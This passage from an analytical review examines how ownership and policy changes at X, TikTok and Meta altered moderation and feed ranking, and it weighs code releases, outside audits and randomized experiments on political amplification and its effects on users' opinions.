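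A policy of limiting the reach of posts instead of deleting them can allow more posts while reducing how many people see them. Suppose that under the old rules Twitter deleted 10 offensive posts out of 1,000 and did not limit the reach of the rest. Under the new rules it deletes none, but cuts the audience of 50 posts by 90%. All 1,000 posts stay up, but the platform may be suppressing more views in total than before, which a count of deleted posts would not show.

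On 14 February 2023, the technology newsletter *Platformer* reported that engineers had multiplied the scores of posts by Musk, the platform's owner, by 1,000 and let them bypass the filters. It said they did this after Musk was angry that his post about the Super Bowl had drawn far fewer views than one by President Biden. Musk had joked in public about making "adjustments" to the algorithm, which Magalhães reads as confirmation. But a few days later Musk denied that the platform had boosted his posts above normal levels, citing views relative to his number of followers. The report relied on unnamed employees, and the code published six weeks later does not show whether it was right, since the company could have removed such a multiplier by then.

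That code showed that the company tracked Musk's posts as a separate category, alongside those of Democrats and Republicans. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, treats this as a direct preference for Musk's posts. The company said it used the categories only to check how changes affected each group, and soon removed them from the code. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University, stresses that the release lacked key parameters and model weights. The published code is consistent with both explanations, because a count of how often Musk's posts appear could be used either to detect favouritism or to guarantee it.

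### The code releases and the 2026 ranking changes

| Release | What X published | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Feed code, with engagement weights in a separate file | The trained models and many settings |
| 2025 | One update of about 65,000 new lines, including Grok's annotations | Live weights, models and prompts |
| January 2026 | A new ranking system, Phoenix, built on Grok's architecture | Live weights, the full trained model and its training data |
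| May 2026 | A version that outsiders could run from end to end | Live weights |
| August 2026 | Live weights and visibility filters | Confirmation that X runs this code |

X did update its 2023 code, but with long gaps. Bekavac and Mayer found changes from July 2023 and a large update in 2025, so Hutchinson (2026) overstates the case in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* by complaining that X never updated the code despite Musk's promises. Because X released the 2025 update all at once, outsiders cannot tell when it had introduced each change.

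On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to release X's new algorithm within seven days, with a further release every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that it arrived on 20 January. According to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, X had removed all the features that engineers had defined by hand, such as whether a post contained an image. The model now uses each user's history to select what to show, which leaves fewer written rules for outsiders to read. heise also suggests that X published the code partly to ease pressure from European regulators, but notes that X had disclosed more than other social networks.

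In its notes, X (2026) dates the next update to 15 May, nearly four months later. In July Musk promised to publish the entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and to let outside reviewers confirm that it matches the running system. The August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*. It came with a tool that Kirk and others on the Twitter Files' lists had lacked, designed to show users whether X had intervened in the ranking of their accounts or posts.

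X also changed how it ranks posts. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, its head of product, announced a boost for posts between people who follow each other. Bier said the algorithm had lacked this information, so replies came from strangers and felt like a "battleground". Zvi, in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, had an AI model count the first 300 items in one feed. The share from followed accounts had risen from 27% to 37%. This fits Bier's account, but the mix in a single feed also varies from day to day.

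In October Musk described new models that predict how long users will view a post and whether they will read it to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents this as a move away from likes, reposts and replies. But the January code already counted long viewing time, so only the better predictions and the focus on whether users finish a post seem to be new. X had not explained the timetable or how much the new signals would count, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a post also doesn't indicate that it is true, since a well-told false story can keep people reading.

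A later change penalises attempts to exploit the formula. Mick reports that in November X introduced labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, if a post is labelled for seeking replies, the ranking ignores its predicted replies. The public code lacks a switch that the penalty needs, so outsiders cannot confirm that the penalty is active.

### "Platform illiberalism" and the free-speech defence

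"The Great Sysop", a 2026 article by Magalhães, Clara Iglesias Keller and Robert Gorwa, is the most systematic account of Twitter's transformation. A sysop, or system operator, ran an early online bulletin board and could change or delete anything on it. The article traces how control over speech on Twitter changed, using a compilation of more than 1,500 events from early 2022 to early 2025.

*Musk's Twitter takeover highlights dangers of owner-dominated social media platforms* (Jones, 2026) describes three stages of change at Twitter. Musk first simplified the old system by removing safety teams and advisory groups. He then took control of major decisions, including those on promotion and rules. Finally, he used these powers to help political groups he supported and weaken their critics. *From Mainstream Platform to Far-Right Network* (Weizenbaum Institute, 2026) calls the result platform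 illiberalism, in which a platform changes its own speech controls along illiberal lines and mobilises in support of illiberal politicians outside it.

One defence of Musk's changes is that they let people say more. The relaxed rules on COVID-19 and gender support this, as do the restored accounts, which included the comedian Kathy Griffin's as well as those of conservatives. Batalha, Silva and Velásquez (2025) conclude in *O caso Twitter/X* that looser moderation can make diverse voices more visible but also favours hate speech.

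The suspended journalists and the banned links suggest that widening speech was not the whole explanation, since looser rules should have protected Musk's critics and competitors too. So does his announcement in June 2023 that X would treat "cisgender", a word for people who are not transgender, as a slur. His dealings with governments are harder to classify. In the first six months under Musk, Twitter fully complied with 83% of government requests to remove content or identify users, up from about half in the year before, according to the news site *Rest of World*. That fits his definition of free speech as whatever the law allows, although it meant less speech in the countries concerned. But in 2024, X defied orders from Brazil's Supreme Court to block accounts, was banned there for more than five weeks, and returned only after it complied. Musk argued that the orders were themselves illegal.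 Magalhães describes the overall pattern as selective disregard of governments.

The external half of the definition also has some documentary support. Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, and in January 2025 he hosted a live conversation on X with Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. But newspaper owners endorse candidates too. The researchers call X a "propaganda machine", a claim that would need evidence that X promoted these politicians beyond their ordinary audience. A chronology of public events can supply only some of that evidence.

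The study is also limited because it follows only one company. Other technology companies cut safety staff in those years too, so some of the events may reflect cost-cutting across the industry. Magalhães had already published the main thesis in December 2024, before the end of the period the study covers. That does not make the thesis wrong, but someone who doubted it might classify some of the 1,500 events differently. The timing is also a problem, because Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform* describes data in which users began posting more slurs some weeks before the sale. The sale had an effect, but it was somewhat temporary and perhaps no larger than the effect of political events at the time.

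The claim that power was centralised has the strongest support. Polls, sudden rules and reversals within days show that decisions depended on Elon Musk alone. Alford and Carter argue in *A Cesspool of Toxicity, Hatred, and Discrimination* (2025) that Musk's free-speech ideology, not just an authoritarian management style, turned X into what many people see as a right-wing platform. If they are right, the charge that he centralised power is partly compatible with the defence that he expanded free speech. Users could express more opinions but lost protection against his personal decisions.

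### TikTok: new owners by act of Congress

In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's US business or face a ban, fearing that China could collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying mainly on the concern about data collection. President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while his administration negotiated a deal.

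The deal closed on 22 January 2026. According to the joint venture's announcement, the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%. The rest belongs to other investors, including Michael Dell's family investment firm. According to a company memo from December 2025, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold 30.1%. On those figures, ByteDance and these affiliates together own half of the venture.

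Who sets the editorial stance depends on more than ownership shares. According to the announcement, the joint venture has authority over content moderation and safety policy in the United States. Its leadership changed less than its ownership. The seven board members, most of them American, include Shou Chew, the head of TikTok worldwide, and the chief executive, Adam Presser, previously ran TikTok's operations and safety work.

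The venture also committed to retraining the recommender on American users' data and keeping it in Oracle's cloud. Retraining updates the model's predictions to fit new data. If half of all viewers worldwide watch a cricket clip to the end but only a tenth of Americans do, a model retrained on American data will show the clip to fewer new American users, even though nobody has changed a rule about cricket. Retraining need not change how much weight the ranking gives each prediction, so the venture could be combining new predictions with ByteDance's old priorities.

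ByteDance keeps more than its 19.9% stake in TikTok's American venture. The global company's US entities still run advertising, marketing and online shopping, and they connect the American app to the rest of TikTok. According to press reports, ByteDance also still owns the recommendation technology and licenses it to the venture. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, questioned whether such a licence was lawful, since the 2024 act prohibits cooperation with ByteDance on running the recommender. The venture's independence depends on the terms of the licence, such as whether the venture may rewrite the code or only retrain the recommender.

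Critics also worried about American influence. DSA Observatory's *Shareholder Control and the New Politics of Platform Regulation* calls the deal a geopolitical power play by the White House and allied billionaires to gain control of Americans' feeds. In September 2025 Trump joked that he would make the app "100% MAGA" if he could, but added that everyone would be treated fairly. Neither remark shows what the owners did later.

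The announcement covered who would decide on content rules but included no new ones. Within days, users reported failed uploads and new videos with no views. Some could not send the name "Epstein" in private messages, and many suspected that the new owners were censoring criticism of the government. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre and said it had no rule against the name. California Governor Gavin Newsom announced a review. Users' reports could not establish the cause, because a technical failure and deliberate suppression can look the same to someone whose video has no views. Telling them apart takes systematic measurements of what accounts see.

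### Meta: a new policy under the same owner

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States and replace it with a version of X's Community Notes. The change moved Meta from a truth-seeking design to one that seeks consensus among users with opposing views.

Meta also lifted restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity, and its revised rules allowed users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. The company said it would use automated filters mainly for serious violations such as terrorism, child abuse and fraud, and would set a higher confidence threshold for removing content. It would act on lesser violations only after someone reported a post. It would also recommend more political content after several years of reducing it, and move its US content review from California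 to Texas.

Meta's main reason for the change was that it removed too many posts by mistake. It was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be wrong. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would now catch less harmful content. He also called the fact-checkers politically biased and described the recent election as a cultural turning point towards free speech. The fact-checkers replied that they had never removed posts, because Meta decided on the penalties for the claims they rated.

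Critics saw the change as an attempt to please the incoming president. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison in a book published in 2024, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to such threats, Trump said, "Probably." A month before the announcement, Magalhães had warned that companies like Meta might change their moderation to please Trump without any explicit request. That successful prediction is some evidence for the critics' view. But Zuckerberg had complained about government pressure on moderation in a letter to Congress in August 2024, before the election, so the reasons he gave were not entirely new. He may also have held these views sincerely and waited for a convenient moment to act.

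In April 2025, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its moderation decisions, said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published no information about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights.

Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the estimated share of Facebook views that went to bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and the share that went to violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. This is roughly the tradeoff that Zuckerberg had described. The figures are hard to interpret because Meta counts mistakes and violations against its own rules. Once the rules permit an insult, it is no longer a violation, and removing it counts as a mistake.

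A platform's editorial stance can change sharply without a sale, as Meta's did, but ownership still matters. In *From Murdoch to Musk*, Leerssen (2025) observes that controlling shareholders started the upheavals at both X and Meta. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders could not have stopped him. Ownership changed most visibly at TikTok, where the first documents contained promises of new control but no announcement of a new editorial stance.

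### What documents can establish

Documents are good evidence of what a company's rules permitted on a given date, how many safety staff it reported and what its owner claimed to want. They can also expose broken promises, such as Musk's moderation council. Even code calls for some caution, because a label's name can mislead. Bekavac and Mayer cite Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which receives a message that certain web addresses are on a "safety blocklist" that includes the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

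Documents are much weaker evidence of effects on feeds. A looser rule may change little if nobody enforced the old one, and a small change in ranking weights may have a large effect if it applies to every post. X's 2025 code, for example, can log how many posts labelled left-wing, right-wing and neutral each user receives, but the logging is off by default, and the code does not show whether X switched it on. If it did, the company may have a direct record of the political balance of its users' feeds, while outsiders have to estimate that balance from accounts they can observe.

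Motives are even harder to establish. Musk may have sincerely believed that the old Twitter censored people, while also wanting more influence and needing to save money. Internal messages could show which reason mattered most in a particular decision, but the companies choose which messages to release, as Musk did with the Twitter Files. It is easier to find out how a change affected feeds, because outsiders can record the posts that accounts receive and compare them across feeds or dates.

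## Outside measurements of what feeds amplify

Amplification is how much more often people see some content under a recommender than under a stated baseline, usually the chronological feed. If left-wing posts would make up 40% of users' chronological feeds but make up 30% of their algorithmic feeds, the recommender has cut the share of left-wing posts by a quarter, whether or not anyone at the company intended that.

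### How outsiders measure a feed

One design compares the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same person. Volunteers install a browser extension that saves posts from both feeds at about the same time. Both feeds start from the same list of followed accounts, so that list cannot explain a difference between them. However, the recommender has learned from each volunteer's past behaviour, and the comparison does not separate the effects of that behaviour from the company's choices. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

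Researchers can avoid that history by using automated test accounts, often called sock puppets. They create new accounts, have each one follow or watch chosen sources, and record what the platform shows it, so they control most of the data the platform has about each account. But scripts imitate people poorly because they don't get bored or angry, and platforms try to detect and block such accounts, which keeps samples small.

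The easiest design to carry out uses the counts of views, likes and reposts that platforms display with each post. It needs no volunteers, and researchers can apply it after an unexpected event. But a view count reflects both how often the platform showed a post and how much people wanted to see it. If views of a senator's posts double, the ranking may have changed, or the senator may just have been in the news.

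A company can do better than any of these by assigning users to feeds at random, which Twitter did for years.

### Twitter before and just after the sale

When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of users on the chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues from Twitter and several universities compared the groups in a 2022 paper in *PNAS* that covered about two million accounts. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left. In Canada, it raised the reach of Conservatives' posts by 167% and that of Liberals' posts by 43%. The researchers did not find that the algorithm favoured the extremes over the mainstream.

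Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) note in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* that Huszár and colleagues found no significant association between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified that politician. A party can still be amplified as a group, because a few popular accounts may supply most of its reach. If the algorithm gives those accounts a large boost, the party's total rises even though its typical member gains nothing.

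These figures come from 2020, when conservatives were accusing Twitter of favouring the left. The company is very unlikely to have been tilting its feed to the right on purpose, so a rightward slant can apparently arise unintentionally. A rightward slant measured after Musk took over in October 2022 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that he introduced it.

The next measurement dates from the 2022 midterm elections. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) present it in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* as a baseline from before the major changes at Twitter. They collected the feeds between 2 and 25 November, starting six days after Musk's purchase closed, so it is not strictly a pre-sale baseline. The recommender was probably still close to the one Musk had bought.

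The researchers created 20 test accounts, each of which began by following one candidate in a close Senate race. Each test account then followed six more accounts twice a day. For half of the test accounts, these came from retweets by people they already followed, and for the other half, from Twitter's suggestions. Twitter restricted two test accounts, leaving 18. Twice a day, the researchers saved the first 50 posts in each test account's two feeds, about 90,000 posts in all. They scored each post's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right) according to whom that author retweeted.

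The algorithmic feed moved the average author's score 0.12 points to the right. Following a politically neutral set of accounts instead of a left-leaning one moved it 0.69 points, and following a right-leaning set moved it 1.54, about 13 times the effect of the algorithm. Even the algorithm's small effect is partly ambiguous, because it showed left-leaning accounts less election content (25% of posts instead of 31%) and authors who ignore politics score close to 0. Replacing some partisan posts with posts about sport would therefore move a left-leaning feed to the "right". That can't explain the results for neutral and right-leaning accounts, whose feeds moved further from the middle.

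The same data can support different findings depending on the denominator. For neutral accounts, links to low-quality sites appeared in 1.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 2.5% in the chronological feed. But they made up 20% of all links in the algorithmic feed, compared with 11% in the chronological one, because the algorithm cut links of every kind. A researcher could report either that Twitter roughly halved exposure to bad sources or that it nearly doubled their share of links. Counting specific election rumours avoids this problem, since posts can spread rumours without links. Right-leaning accounts came across at least one such rumour in 28% of sessions with the algorithmic feed and 14% with the chronological one.

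The test accounts never liked or replied to anything, so these figures describe how the recommender treats a user when it has little data besides the list of accounts they follow. The figures cannot show how it treats someone who has been arguing on the platform for months.

### Two weeks in February 2023

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Americans between 11 and 27 February 2023 and asked them about the posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much posts normally vary). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average algorithmic post would be angrier than about 68% of chronological posts. Among political posts alone, the difference in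 anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Partisanship and hostility towards the other side were both 0.24 standard deviations higher in the algorithmic feed.

The algorithm's selection also made users feel worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, instead of what they reacted to, the feeds became less angry and hostile, but users may also have seen fewer posts from the other side.

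None of this shows whether the algorithm favoured the left or the right. To find out, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) analysed the same two weeks of feeds in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, so their study is not an independent confirmation. About 77% of the participants leaned left, so the team matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones of similar age, education and other characteristics. They then counted how many of these 376 people saw each account in each feed.

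The algorithm increased exposure to right-leaning accounts and reduced exposure to left-leaning ones in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Right-leaning accounts appeared in Democrats' algorithmic feeds about twice as often as the Democrats' follow lists would predict. Musk gained the most, with his posts reaching 179 participants in the algorithmic feed, compared with 94 in the chronological one. The Associated Press reached 40 fewer participants in the algorithmic feed, and the *New York Times* reached 33 fewer. A field experiment on X also found more conservative and activist posts and less traditional news in the algorithmic feed, according to Nature Asia (2026).

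Efstratiou and colleagues then fitted a regression to 2,667 accounts to estimate how much each characteristic of an account mattered to its gains when the others were equal. Accounts gained if they posted more agitating material, meaning posts that stir up conflict, or if Musk had replied to or retweeted them since buying the company. Once the regression included these characteristics, leaning right no longer brought any advantage over being politically neutral. The team concludes that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of how they behaved and because Musk paid attention to them.

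I would not read this as clearing the algorithm of political bias.

Left-leaning accounts still lost ground in the same regression, so the gap between left and right narrowed but did not close. Controlling for Musk's attention is also problematic. He interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice the number expected by chance, and 28 left-leaning ones, about half the number expected. If his attention increases an account's reach, this imbalance could be one way he slants the feed. Alternatively, he may have been replying to accounts that the algorithm was already showing him.

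Data collection began the day before the Super Bowl. *Platformer* reported that the game led engineers to boost Musk's posts, and his doubled reach is consistent with that report. But his was also the account that most participants followed, and ranking by engagement tends to favour accounts that are already popular. A daily count of how many participants saw his posts would be a better test, because the count should jump if engineers switched on a multiplier during the study.

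The study also found that paying subscribers gained no more than unverified accounts, even though the code published a month later boosted their scores. The algorithmic feed mixed the camps more than the chronological one did, in that participants on the same side were less likely to see the same accounts. This counts against the idea that recommenders isolate people in echo chambers, and fits Törnberg's account, in which contact with distant opponents divides people.

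### The break of 13 July 2024

The best-known evidence that X changed its ranking to help one side comes from public engagement counts. In *Tech billionaire Elon Musk's social media posts have had a 'sudden boost'*, Andrejevic and Graham (2024) compared Musk's account with those of other prominent users, and then Republican-leaning accounts with Democratic-leaning ones. They looked for a structural break, a date when the typical level of engagement shifts, and found one around 13 July 2024. Musk's posts then drew 138% more views and 238% more retweets than before.

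That rise alone says little, since everyone may have gained. According to their abstract, which Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* reproduces, engagement did shift for all the accounts they examined. They therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

$$\text{extra change} = (M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

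Here $M$ is Musk's average engagement and $C$ is that of the comparison accounts. Suppose the comparison accounts' views rose by 50%, a figure invented for this example. If Musk's views are set to 100 before the break, they reached 238 after it. They would have reached 150 if they had grown at the same rate as the others, so the extra change is 88, and his views are 59% higher than expected.

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the accounts equally, such as more people opening the app. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is doubtful on this date. On 13 July a gunman shot at Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. heise online's *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date* ties the break to the shooting, while the abstract ties it to the endorsement. It is impossible to tell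 from the data whether the shooting, the endorsement or a change in the code caused it. People had an obvious reason to read more from Republicans and Musk, and the Republican convention, which opened two days after the shooting, may have sustained that interest.

Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones, but not more retweets or likes, which is some evidence that the ranking changed. If the public had become keener on Republican posts, more people should have shared them too, whereas a recommender that pushed posts to less interested people would mainly raise views. But this is an inference from a small number of accounts, and people also look at posts out of curiosity, without wanting to endorse them. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* rightly calls the findings preliminary.

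X could settle much of this by splitting the views by source. A boost in ranking should raise views from the For You feed, while public interest should also raise views from searches, profile visits and links on other sites.

### Replies and the autumn of 2024

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford-led study of outrage mentioned earlier, appeared a few weeks later and suggests how a feed could become slanted without any boost. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and gave them a standard questionnaire that ranks 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. A language model then rated how strongly the posts in their feeds expressed each value. The researchers considered only posts from accounts that participants followed, and examined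 which of these the algorithm picked for the For You feed.

The team measured alignment with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a person's order of values matches the order in the feed exactly and −1 if it is the reverse:

| Alignment with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
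| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (0.302), with no difference between the parties. The mismatch arose when the algorithm chose among those posts. It favoured posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring and protecting nature.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. Democrats sometimes reply to posts to object to them, and because the algorithm weights predicted replies heavily, it shows them more posts to object to. In an article on the news site Stuff, members of the team call the weight on replies "the smoking gun". That is too strong, because replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded, and only 961 reactions had the necessary labels, which implies about 65 replies. In the paper, the team more cautiously writes that the mechanism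 still needs a causal test. The article also states that amplified content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. That ratio is unreliable because the Republican figure is close to zero, and in the team's replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Evidence conflicts on how much replies matter. In Li and Gao's simulation, cutting the reply weight to its August 2026 value hardly changed the order of posts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports a different account from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to the study, Bier wrote that the predictor of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, and that boosting predicted replies to friends' posts had reduced ragebait about tenfold. Bier gave no data, but the simulation may have missed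 an effect if ragebait results from what the model learns about one person's arguments rather than from the size of the reply weight.

### TikTok before and after its sale

TikTok also had a slant before it changed owners. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran automated test accounts for 27 weeks in 2024, while ByteDance still controlled the app. Each account ran on its own phone, with a simulated location in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most spent a day watching up to 400 videos from one party's supporters, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

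Accounts that had watched Republican videos received about 11.5% more material favourable to their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more material from the other side, and nearly all of that difference came from attacks. Videos criticising Democrats made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while videos criticising Republicans made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts. Both groups rarely saw videos praising the opposing party.

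The team built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had followed only public counts such as likes, comments and plays. The actual skew was larger than these models predicted. Engagement could still be the cause, because TikTok also knows how long people watch each video, which outsiders cannot see. The training videos for the two parties also came from somewhat different kinds of accounts. Eight of the 12 Democratic sources were officeholders' accounts, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, whose audiences may have different tastes.

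Users suspected TikTok of censoring posts after its sale. Eight academics tested this in *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026), using keywords to track public videos about immigration raids, Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shootings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Posts on all of these subjects fell to almost zero on 25 January, but so did posts containing "recipe" and "oscar". Posts about the shootings recovered within about a day. Censors would have had no reason to suppress recipes, so the pattern fits TikTok's explanation of a technical failure.

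The check could detect only large changes in whole subjects. If TikTok had hidden a modest number of posts criticising the immigration agency while promoting posts that praised it, the total for "ICE" might have looked normal. The academics also could not check the complaints about private messages. TikTok denied changing its algorithm, but Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight, told NPR that outsiders had no way to verify such statements, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

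Ibrahim and Girmay looked for subtler suppression in April 2026. They recorded public counts every hour for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: Trump, Israel and Palestine, and immigration enforcement. When they analysed all 556,946 hourly records together, as much earlier work does, they found a gap in reach between the sides with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference.

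The gap mostly vanished when they counted each account once. A video's view total at 3 p.m. is almost the same as its total at 2 p.m., so the second record adds hardly any information. Treating the two as independent, an error statisticians call pseudoreplication, is like asking 67 people the same question thousands of times and reporting a survey of half a million. The rest of the gap reflected differences in account size and language, since many of the pro-Palestinian videos were in Arabic. The same caution applies to Andrejevic and Graham's comparison, which has many posts but few accounts.

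Ibrahim and Girmay can rule out moderate or large suppression of videos about Trump and about Israel and Palestine, but not small effects, and they had too few videos about immigration enforcement to draw any conclusion. They found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts received more reactions per view, and argue that a more engaged audience explains the suspicion better than suppression does. They acknowledge that the higher rate doesn't exclude suppression. A platform that showed posts only to an author's most devoted followers would also raise reactions per view.

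Their result is consistent with the skew found in 2024, because the earlier study measured what viewers receive and the later one measured how many views creators' posts get. TikTok could show videos attacking Democrats to Democrats, and videos attacking Republicans mostly to people who enjoy them, while giving both kinds the same number of views.

### Three explanations of a slanted feed

The simplest explanation is that someone at the company deliberately raises the scores of favoured people or views. The case for this is strongest for Musk's own posts, given *Platformer*'s report and his reach in February 2023. It is weaker for Republicans in general, because the slant already existed on Twitter in 2020 and on TikTok in 2024, and neither platform's owners had an obvious motive to help the American right.

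Engagement ranking can also favour one side by accident. If right-leaning accounts post more agitating material, or left-leaning users argue more with their opponents, a formula with no term for party will still produce a partisan feed. This explanation fits the most evidence, including the slants that existed before the sales. But once the company's staff know that a weight favours one side, the company is responsible for choosing to keep it.

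The third possibility is that the users changed. Conservatives may have returned or posted more after the sale, and liberals may have left. Daniel Hickey and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, found that the weekly rate of hate speech on X was about 50% higher through May 2023 than in the months before the purchase, and that likes on hateful posts doubled. They could not attribute the rise to a particular policy, and it began shortly before the sale. They counted what users posted and liked, not what the recommender showed, so their result is evidence of changed behaviour rather than amplification. Epstein, lead author on the 2024 feed study, told 404 Media that a larger supply of right-wing posts might explain why Democrats saw more provocation.

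With the right records, the three explanations make different predictions:

| Data | Deliberate weighting | Engagement ranking | Changed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of posts with the same predicted reactions | One side scores higher | Equal | Equal |
| The same posts, ranked again with other reaction weights | Slant remains | Slant changes | Slant mostly remains |
| Each side's share of all new posts | Little change | Little change | Changes |

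Companies hold the scores and predictions, and the weights X published in August 2026 are only part of what the first two rows require. Even complete scores would not show whether managers chose a reply weight because they knew which side it would help. Posts with the same predicted reactions would still get equal scores, so only internal messages would reveal the purpose.

The explanations can also reinforce each other. A boost for one side may drive the other side's users away, and the recommender then learns from the reactions of those who stay. To detect this, researchers would need to follow the same users and their feeds through a change of owner, with some users randomly assigned to a chronological feed throughout. No outside team has such a record for TikTok's sale. Ibrahim and colleagues had to stop collecting feeds after 11 November 2024, when TikTok stepped up its detection of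 automated accounts. The new owners took over 14 months later.

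## Experiments and panel surveys on users' opinions

Audits can show that a feed leans to one side, but not whether it changes anyone's mind. To learn that, researchers have to ask users for their opinions and compare their answers with those of people who saw something else. Some teams have assigned feeds at random, and others have used panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions over several years.

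### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta let outside academics change the feeds of consenting users. The academics controlled the analysis, and Meta had no right to block the results. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not measurably change.

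Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo-chamber account more directly. They first measured how common echo chambers were among American adults on Facebook. The median user got about half of what they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and 15% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from their own side.

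The team then ranked like-minded sources lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers from late September to late December 2020. Like-minded content made up 36.2% of these volunteers' feeds, compared with 53.7% for the others. Most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning, and the share from the opposing side was only 7 percentage points higher. These volunteers also reacted to a larger fraction of the like-minded posts they still saw.

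None of the eight main attitude measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

One reason may be that little of what people see on Facebook is political. Volunteers with the altered feed saw about 51 fewer like-minded items a day. For the median American user, 6.9% of content was political, and at that rate only three or four of the 51 items would have been about politics.

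These results are evidence against the idea that isolation on Facebook was driving Americans apart in 2020, but they are not conclusive. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, and adding more might have had a larger effect. Facebook may also have influenced people years before the experiment, although the results did not depend on when participants had joined. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so Guess and colleagues' baseline was not the usual algorithmic feed.

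The attitude measures could also have missed a shift of all users in the same direction, because most of them recorded whether users had moved closer to their own side's positions. If a feed had pushed everyone slightly to the right, conservatives would have moved closer to their side and liberals further from theirs, and the average might not have changed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

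*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. X let every user choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers only had to pay people to stay on one of them. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

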